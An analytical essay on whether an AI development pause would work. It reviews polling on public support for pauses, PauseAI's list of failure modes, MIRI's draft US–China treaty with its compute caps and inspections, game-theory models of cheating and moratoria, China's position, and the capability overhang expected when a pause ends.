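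When people rate several goals, they tend to rate safety highest. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

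So support for restrictions doesn't come only from people overlooking China. But losing a lead is a different drawback from leaving a risk of catastrophe in place. A voter might be willing to give up the lead without considering that a Chinese company could build the dangerous system that American companies had agreed not to.

An undated survey by America's New Majority Project comes closer to addressing leakage. It found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and that 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States. At least 40 percent therefore held both views.

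The same arithmetic can be applied to a pause. If people in Verasight's survey distrusted China's government as much as those in the other survey did, at least 41 percent of them both favored a pause and doubted that China would keep an agreement. That would be about six in ten of the pause's supporters. The estimate is rough because the surveys had different samples and dates, but it makes it unlikely that most supporters imagine the whole world observing a pause.

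The combination cannot show how much risk supporters think would remain. Verasight did not propose an agreement with China, and a supporter who distrusts China might want American companies to stop anyway because she thinks they are far ahead and the most likely to cause a catastrophe. Another might expect China to cheat but still consider the pause worthwhile. A third might support a pause and distrust China without ever connecting the two opinions. All three would give the same answers, but only the third values the pause as if it eliminated the risk.

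America's New Majority Project also asked its respondents about limits again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits fell from 66 percent to 50 percent, and support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19 percent to 33 percent. Some respondents may have overlooked foreign developers at first and then corrected themselves. But the question presented Chinese leadership as a threat, so it may have just made them more afraid of China. It would be fairer to remind respondents that some dangerous work would continue abroad, without naming a country.

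| Poll | Measure | Support | Rival or cost mentioned | Certainty in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Temporary pause | 67% | None | None |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause | 64% | None | "Proven" safe |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Off switch | 86% | None | "Guaranteed" |
| Demand Progress | Safety before release | 79% | None | "Prove" |
| Balara, 2025 | Careful development | About 80% | Rivals might get ahead | None |
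| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules | Majority | China might take the lead | None |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits on rapid development | 66%, then 50% | None, then China | None |

As the pollsters describe them, none of these questions included details about how the measure would be enforced or how much danger would remain. A poll on a different technology shows that people can hear about a ban's weaknesses and still support it. The University of Maryland presented respondents with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies who ignored the ban could gain an advantage. Yet 74 percent still favored working toward the treaty. Many of them evidently accepted that the drawbacks were real and still thought the ban was worth having. Voters might treat an AI pause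 the same way, though an enemy's battlefield weapon is a more limited danger than an AI system nobody can control.

### When voters can choose something else

Someone who thinks a ban eliminates the risk, and values that highly, should be reluctant to accept ordinary regulation instead. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, and 63 percent chose the ban. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent the ban. Therefore, at least two-thirds of the voters who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

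Support for banning local data centers also depended on the alternative. 57 percent wanted a ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did when it came with safety requirements and help for displaced workers. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes an earlier poll that offered four approaches, including pausing the technology as a whole, in which 80 percent chose mandatory standards.

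This is the best evidence in the polls against a widespread attachment to bans. It is weaker evidence against an attachment to zero risk, because the institute described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. A voter who took that literally could conclude that the standards would also eliminate the danger, without stopping development. The poll would be more informative if it had stated a chance of failure for each option.

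People who say yes to a pause may not want AI development to stop. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both. Some of them may want a pause now and slow development later. Others may simply approve of anything cautious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month as the Data for Progress poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

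### Expecting superhuman AI anyway

In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67 percent of adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 percent expected technological limits or governments to prevent it. At least 31 percent of adults, nearly half of those who supported an immediate pause, must therefore have both supported the pause and expected superhuman AI to arrive.

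People may expect superhuman AI because they doubt that governments will adopt a pause. They could still think that a pause, once adopted, would work perfectly, so their expectation doesn't show that they think a pause would fail. To test that, the survey would have needed a question about what they expected if the pause went ahead.

People who know less about AI may be more likely to expect that superhuman AI will be prevented. The survey tested respondents on what current AI systems can do, and 31 percent of low scorers expected superhuman AI to be prevented, compared with 15 percent of high scorers. An immediate pause was also the second most popular approach among low scorers, but it was not in the top three among high scorers. Better information might therefore reduce both this expectation and support for a pause.

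However, 39 percent of low scorers also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group. Some of them apparently approved of whatever they were asked about. The pattern also reverses for self-reported knowledge, since 36 percent of those who called themselves advanced or expert expected prevention. These results are too inconsistent to show that ignorance about AI leads people to overvalue a pause.

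### PauseAI's list of failures

Campaigners have thought about leakage much more than the average poll respondent. The activist group PauseAI has a page on how its proposed treaty could fail. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* covers 13 problems, and these are among the most important:

| What could go wrong | PauseAI's remedy | What the remedy depends on |
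|---|---|---|
| Other countries carry on | A treaty, backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, force | Major powers join and enforce it |
| Developers work in secret | Track chip sales and look for large facilities | Dangerous AI keeps needing many chips |
| Capability jumps when the pause ends | Pause better hardware and methods too, and resume only when safe | Governments can control research and keep waiting |
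| Safety research stalls | Approve some training runs | Regulators can tell which runs are safe |
| Politicians adopt a weak version | Communicate clearly and consistently | Campaigners influence the final text |
| The pause comes too late | Push for one now | Governments respond in time |

PauseAI doesn't believe that every pause would eliminate the risk. It accepts that a badly designed pause could be worse than none, for example if it bound one country and let a less responsible developer build advanced AI first. Belrose had accused supporters of comparing an ideal pause with ordinary politics, but on this page, at least, PauseAI tells its supporters to expect a political compromise. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty also admit limits to what it could stop.

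However, PauseAI gives no probability for any of the 13 problems it lists, so a reader can't tell how much they lower its estimate of what a pause would achieve. Because the list includes a remedy for each problem, a reader could conclude that the remaining risk is close to zero.

PauseAI expresses suitable doubts about some of the remedies. It says that economic sanctions "may be sufficient", that a cap on capabilities would be tricky to enforce, and that software is harder to trace than hardware. If safety research stalls, its fallback is to try to make people more intelligent by other means. That is very speculative, but it shows that PauseAI does not simply assume approved training runs would solve the problem.

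Other arguments for a pause work only because of how they define it. One worry is that careless companies could catch up with the leaders during a pause and be in front when it ends. PauseAI replies that it wants the pause to last until people can prove AI can be built safely, so nobody should end up building unsafe AI afterwards. It responds to the danger of a sudden jump partly by saying that governments should not resume development until they know how to make it safe. But setting this condition does not ensure that governments will follow it. They could give in to pressure, accept a weak proof, or change hands. Even with a good proof, someone would still have to stop companies from using cheaper, more dangerous methods.

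Pseudocertainty could arise here because it is easy to remember that the pause ends safely and forget that this depends on governments holding out until AI is safe. It depends on other conditions too. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that every major AI power joins the treaty, an 80 percent chance that inspectors then catch any secret project, and a 60 percent chance that governments wait for good evidence of safety. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three succeed, giving the pause that PauseAI describes, is only about 29 percent. That figure doesn't capture the pause's whole value, because a pause that failed at one step might still gain valuable time.

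Clear communication, the remedy for a weak political compromise, is the least convincing of the remedies. It may help campaigners explain what they want, but legislators and foreign governments will decide the terms of any pause. If a weak pause could be worse than none, PauseAI also needs to say which compromises it would oppose. Otherwise it could help pass a pause that fails PauseAI's own standards.

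### Slogans

Shorter messages leave out most of these complications. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders described the Sanders–Casar bill as legislation "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase covers the companies the bill can reach but does not mention its international clause.

William Lawrence, then the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI models and data centers in a video that Common Dreams quotes. He said that "even a 5% chance" of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great. He blamed the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and said only the federal government had the power to intervene. His 5 percent standard makes sense as a reason to change course. But if a 5 percent risk is unacceptable whatever the alternatives, so is a pause that leaves that much risk. An American pause that cut the risk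 from 10 percent to 6 would be unacceptable by that standard even if it were the best option available.

Such statements are poor evidence of what their speakers believe, because almost any campaign leaves the weaknesses of its proposal out of its slogans. An opponent of a pause who promises to "beat China" also leaves out the chance of losing control of the winning system. The slogans matter more for what they might lead others to believe. Someone who sees one in a press release or a short video may never see the list of failures on PauseAI's page, which reaches people who look for it.

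### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested directly whether people value an AI pause as if it eliminated the risk. Researchers could adapt an experiment from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) to test this. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical AI regulations. Each regulation put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. These features varied independently, so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

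People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Across the seven countries people preferred international rules, but Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The American result is only weak evidence that Americans don't worry much about work moving abroad, because the experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, where a domestic rule can often address much of the problem. The overall preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where the dangers most obviously cross borders.

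Americans may also differ over which international body they would trust. In the survey behind RAND's figures, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked who should manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "None of the above". Among people who chose a kind of institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, even though most respondents wanted the United States to lead. People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, which fits a concern about covering everyone. But neither study told people how much dangerous development would continue.

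Researchers could test this directly by telling four randomly chosen groups about a pause that lets 0, 1, 10 or 50 percent of dangerous development continue. They would adjust the starting risk so that the pause always removes the same amount of risk. The figures below are chances of catastrophe in 10,000 and assume that risk falls in proportion to the development stopped.

| Development that continues | Risk without the pause | Risk with the pause | Reduction |
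|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 1% | 909 | 9 | 900 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |

The important comparison is between pauses that leave a 0 percent risk and a 1 percent risk, because they are nearly identical. If support dropped sharply between them but barely changed between 1 and 10 percent, people would be placing extra value on eliminating risk entirely. A gradual decline across all four groups would be harder to interpret because the starting risks also differ. The researchers should tell participants that each figure covers the whole future, because people who imagine a yearly risk have a sound reason to value eliminating it more.

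A yes-or-no question might miss the effect if nearly everyone said yes. It would be better to ask what people would give up, such as how many years they would wait for new medical treatments. The researchers could also give four other groups the same four sets of figures for a licensing system. If support for licensing dropped just as much at 1 percent, the premium would apply to zero risk in general and not specifically to pauses.

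That experiment measures how people weigh a risk they know a pause would leave, but it doesn't show what they assume when nobody mentions remaining risk. The experiment modeled on the vaccine studies could show that if researchers added a third group and told it that the pause would leave no risk. If people who were told nothing about remaining risk supported the pause as strongly as the third group, and much more strongly than people who were told some would remain, they would be valuing it as if it eliminated risk. After measuring support, researchers should ask them how much risk they thought would remain, since some might have expected risk to remain and supported the pause for other reasons. Asking earlier would remind them of the remaining risk and spoil the test.

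To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support from 60 percent to 55, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. The eight groups in the pause and licensing comparison would therefore need about 12,000 people in total, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. The researchers would have to study campaigners separately, because members of a group like PauseAI have already read about evasion and overhang, and the public's answers would be little guide to how much weight campaigners give to either.

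## Who would keep building during a pause

During a pause, a government could enforce the rules on its own citizens fairly well, since it has courts, tax records and search warrants. Secret work by another government is much harder to stop. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a detailed plan for stopping such work. Aaron Scher and the other drafters describe its numbers as guesses that would need further study.

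### How the draft agreement would stop cheating

The draft limits both the computing power used to train a model and the number of chips anyone can keep without inspection. It counts chips by their equivalent in H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
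| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running nonstop, the chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the training cap with a small legal cluster is impractical. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the cap and had released many of them for anyone to download. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training.

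Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 chips and bring it under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough to run a model but not to train one. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

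The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In an appendix, the drafters expect authorities to find clusters of more than 100 chips by day 100 but to need up to two years for smaller ones. A cluster of 99 chips could reach the training cap in about four months, so its owner might finish several prohibited models before anyone found the cluster. That would be a serious breach but probably not a catastrophe, because the drafters set the cap below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous. But they based that judgment on 2025 training methods, and better methods allow developers to train more capable models under the same cap.

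Monitors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. They would halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This seems feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Chips that people already own are a bigger problem. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A thousand H100s could reach the training cap in 12 days. The drafters are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site that small.

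Restrictions on research are necessary because better methods would undermine every other limit. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that spreads training across many small sites, or that improves AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might be able to track many of them. But the drafters admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice while working on a kind of AI that needs few chips.

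A country that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to a site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But every challenge inspection would need the consent of all members of an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries' intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other side would have to decide how to respond without knowing what was at the site.

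Penalties begin with extra monitoring, confiscation of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb it, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These threats might work against a small state but are less believable against China or the United States, which could answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons whatever they had promised. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program.

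### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail without inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its leading sponsors, but was secretly expanding its own weapons program when the convention took effect in 1975. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that outwardly did civilian research and made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992.

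MIRI expects that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would be at risk of leaks because so many people would have to work on it. The Soviet case shows that a police state can keep most people on a secret project quiet for more than a decade. A secret AI project might need much less time.

AI should be easier to inspect, however. A large data center uses a lot of electricity and is visible from space, whereas a weapons laboratory needs little power and can look like a vaccine plant. The convention also had no inspectors, so its failure is poor evidence about an agreement with them. Inspections might also have weakened one motive for cheating, the suspicion that the other side was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program of their own.

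The world has survived both the Soviet breach and the spread of nuclear weapons because nobody used the weapons in a war. That kind of restraint wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control.

### How long a secret program would need

Cheating on a pause succeeds only if the other side fails to respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time the other side would have. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind have agreed to stop improving their AI. The follower then resumes in secret and tries to surpass the leader's frozen models.

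The follower gains ground through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. In his example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but this share falls as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month, it closes an initial gap *G* in ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d* months. Gan's full model also lets research speed up over time, and he sets its inputs so that a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

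That time shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months, and that a fourfold increase in computing power doubles the speed of research. A country that starts cheating later therefore needs to make the same amount of progress but can make it faster.

| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up |
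|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Gan then considers when cheating would be worthwhile. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from cheating undetected. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both get the race payoff. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught in time, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's example, the most monitoring they will fund gives a 32 percent chance of discovery only if they have at least 6.9 months to detect cheating. By month 18.9 they have less time than that, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

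A five-year pause, such as the one in Plan A, would then lose its support with more than three years left. Planning a longer pause barely changes when that happens, because the timing depends on how fast a cheater could catch up. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, the agreement would hold longer, until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, it would hold until at least month 31.8. By then, the three-year pause in the example would be too close to its end for a cheater to catch up.

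It would also help to stop adding chips. Computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and that growth is the only reason the catch-up time falls in Gan's model. MIRI's draft lets the council limit chip production for much the same reason. Gan's result is therefore a strong argument against a long pause that covers only training, but a much weaker one against a pause that also limits chips.

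He acknowledges that his dates depend heavily on invented payoffs. To get them, he also assumes that temporarily passing the frozen frontier is a decisive victory. In one of his examples, a cheating follower overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first.

Beliefs about the danger also affect whether the agreement holds. It relies on the threat to resume racing, and a government that considers a race nearly suicidal may prefer to keep waiting even after it catches a cheater. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat is not believable for the first six months, and the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. When he assumes a much lower risk, the agreement fails almost at once because the countries gain too little from a pause to justify the monitoring. MIRI's drafters avoid the first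 problem by threatening to destroy the cheater's chips instead of resuming a race, but that threat could start a war.

Even when Gan's agreement works, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement makes cheating a bad bet for a calculating government, but far from impossible. Soviet leaders kept their biological program going for years despite the risk of embarrassment, so it would be unwise to assume every government calculates this way.

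### What could make a pause unenforceable

Governments could enforce a pause today that they might be unable to enforce in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could cause this. Barnett helped draft MIRI's agreement, and is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a long pause in 2023. He considers four of the developments reversible, including a refusal to accept inspections and a lack of will to punish cheating. He thinks six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, and the other five almost impossible.

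Better training methods are one of those five, because nobody can make researchers forget them. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's level. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, people could train an equally capable one within MIRI's cap after about four years at the slower rate, or less than 14 months at the faster one. A ban on research should slow this decline, but it would have to start before the methods spread.

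Once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The largest downloadable models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had. Inspectors would then have to check how people were using even small clusters, which would be far more intrusive than watching data centers.

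Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. When he and his colleagues drafted the agreement in 2025, they saw no clear sign that existing models could do this, so their draft let people keep running them. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down. Today's models may already meet Barnett's definition. If so, a pause would have to restrict their use as well as the training of new ones. Limits on human researchers would also achieve less, since AI could do some of the forbidden work.

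He recommends that governments start preparing now by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and developing ways to monitor how chips are used. These steps don't commit anyone to a pause, and he expects them to cost relatively little. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it also means nobody can tell how much time is left.

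### If the United States paused alone

Displacement doesn't require secrecy, because if the United States stopped by itself, Chinese companies could carry on as before. MIRI's drafters and Amodei estimate that these companies are usually less than a year behind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a September report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index, a 2.7 percent gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models. This difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into months, because the last few percent can take a long time to gain. Still, none of these figures suggests that the United States could stop for several years and stay ahead.

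The United States could probably stop for longer than its lead suggests. If Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American ones, they will slow down when there is less to learn. That is why the follower in Gan's model needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But Gan derived the 81 percent share he assigns to this diffusion from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time. If the real share is smaller, the United States has less time.

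China also depends on foreign chips. It makes some notable AI chips, but its laboratories have relied on Nvidia processors in overseas data centers. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for much of that access. The Business Times reported that month that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access completely. Such controls could make a unilateral pause safer, though perhaps not by much. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds a month and a half to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds about three months. Preventing leaks of American methods could therefore matter more than restricting chips.

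Gan also estimates how much risk would remain. His example assumes a 75 percent chance that the leader's own development would end in catastrophe if it continued at full speed. The first column of results assumes the danger ends when one country reaches the most advanced stage, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. The second assumes the danger continues until both countries reach that stage.

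| Course | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries continue |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first case, a one-year unilateral pause reduces risk nearly as much as a one-year mutual pause, which leaves a risk of 27 percent. The leader uses the time for safety research, resumes just before the follower passes it, and still finishes first. In the second case, the follower's less careful development cancels most of the benefit. A supporter who counted only the American laboratories would expect a large reduction in risk in both cases and would greatly overestimate it in the second.

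Rules that only slow the leader can increase the total risk, even if they make the leader's own companies safer. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers work with the model from a fixed number of months earlier, which resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed. It cuts the risk from the leader's own development from 75 to 68 percent, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 87 percent. This is because the delay comes mostly near the end, when both countries' models are most dangerous. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about when the danger peaks.

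Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. In its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is convenient for a company that profits from continuing. It is also plausible, since Anthropic's American competitors are within a few months of it and can hire its staff more easily than developers on another continent can copy its work. But Anthropic's own delay in training its next model shows that the argument doesn't rule out every pause.

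House Speaker Mike Johnson applies the argument to countries. According to Qi, who cites Reuters, Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The claim about China is a reasonable objection to a pause by the United States alone, at least one of more than a year, but it doesn't apply to a pause that China also observes. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about self-regulation, because companies that fear losing to China will be reluctant to restrain themselves.

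### Whether China would join

Chinese officials and experts have so far been suspicious of American talk of slowing down. Qi quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, who thinks American companies want everyone else to slow down while they continue. Amodei made this suspicion easier to believe by combining his September proposal with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering" and called for inclusive development.

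Senior advisers went further at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report on the forum. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those for airlines. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

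These remarks suggest that China will not soon agree to a general pause, but they are weaker evidence that it would reject a ban on superintelligence. The advisers were answering proposals from American company heads, and nobody had offered them a treaty that bound both countries. Gao also accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals, the kind of system that many supporters of a ban fear. He might want to wait until such a system exists before restricting it, though, and MIRI's drafters think that would be too late.

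Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The United States had already announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September.

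MIRI envisions reaching its proposed agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure lines between officials. Talks between the US and China have produced roughly that much. Training limits enforced by inspectors would come later, and neither government has said it wants them. Any estimate today of the value of a US–China pause should therefore include a heavy discount for the chance that the pause never begins.

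### When a moratorium would serve both countries

Johnson and the Chinese advisers both assume that stopping would harm their country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find out when that is true. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner was racing, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries equally.

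If two equally capable countries are in a contest where the loser gets nothing, and both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If one races while the other pauses, and skill mostly decides the outcome, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82 percent. After allowing for catastrophe, it has a 70 percent chance of a safe win and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by about 20 percentage points and its chance of catastrophe by 12. It should pause if it considers catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

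That is enough to keep a country in a pause that its rival observes. If the rival is racing, the country has to be much more afraid of catastrophe before it will stop alone. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for two equal countries:

| Situation | Catastrophe must be this many times as bad as winning is good, if the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, skill mostly decides | 1.6 | 8.9 |
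| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both countries race even if both would be better off pausing. Above the upper threshold, both pause even without a promise from the other. Between the two, each does what it expects the other to do, so trust and inspections can decide the outcome. Anything that makes losing less bad, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI, makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

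If the contest is unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races. This happens if, for example, the leader would have a 90 percent chance of winning against a rival that made the same choice, and catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. The leader has little reason to take risks because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower has a real chance only if it hurries. In this situation, a big American lead would make it easier for the United States to stop and harder to persuade China to do the same.

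Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume because fear of losing control has grown since 2023. Most of their evidence comes from Western polls, expert statements and government safety institutes. It includes an international declaration on AI risks that China signed in 2023, but little about how Chinese leaders weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance of victory.

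The 15 percent risk figure matters at least as much. If a government thinks racing carries a 2 percent risk and gives the same speed advantage, the lower threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to about 18. So two governments could agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether to stop. An American administration that trusts companies to regulate themselves presumably puts the risk closer to 2 percent than to 15.

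The model also leaves out secret cheating, and it assumes that a country that pauses and later wins has no chance of causing a catastrophe. Critics accuse supporters of a pause of making this same assumption. If, more realistically, a 5 percent risk remained even when the winner had paused, and racing still gave the same advantage in speed, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. An imperfect pause could still be the better choice for a government that regards human extinction as many times worse than losing a race, provided it believed that its rival would pause too.

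## Whether capability would jump when a pause ends

Even a pause that everyone obeys has to end, and AI could then become far more capable within months because of the overhang that has built up. This overhang may be unused computing power (compute overhang), better training methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale (algorithmic overhang), or both. A supporter who considers only the risk during the pause will miss this danger.

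### How the potential builds up

Suppose a law bars companies for three years from training any model stronger than today's. Chip factories keep running, and companies keep buying chips to serve customers with existing models. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, it will be 8 times as large when the pause ends.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, after three years each chip does the work of 27. The two gains multiply because the better methods apply to the extra chips too. The first big training run after the pause could therefore have 8 × 27, or 216, times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the methods) of the last one before it.

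These growth rates are illustrative. The jump is much smaller if the pause also restricts chips or research:

| During a three-year pause | Gain in computing power | Gain from methods | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| The stock of chips stops growing | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Research on methods stops | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Both grow at half the pace | 2.8 | 5.2 | 15 |
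| Both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping research does more than freezing the stock of chips in this example, but inspectors can monitor chips much more easily than research. MIRI's draft agreement restricts both. The Sanders–Casar pause, as its sponsors describe it, covers model training, although Sanders's separate bill to halt data center construction would limit growth in computing power.

Overhang would at most return AI to the path it would have followed without a pause. A 216-fold jump at the end of a three-year pause would match the increase that the same growth would have produced in steps over those years.

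The figure of 216 also depends on nobody training a better model during the pause, which a compute cap can't ensure. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers under such a cap would still make progress through better data and methods. They would use the 27-fold gain as it arrived, leaving only the 8-fold gain in computing power for when the pause ends. A compute cap therefore leads to a smaller jump than a complete stop, but only because it allows more progress during the pause.

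### How fast chips and methods are improving

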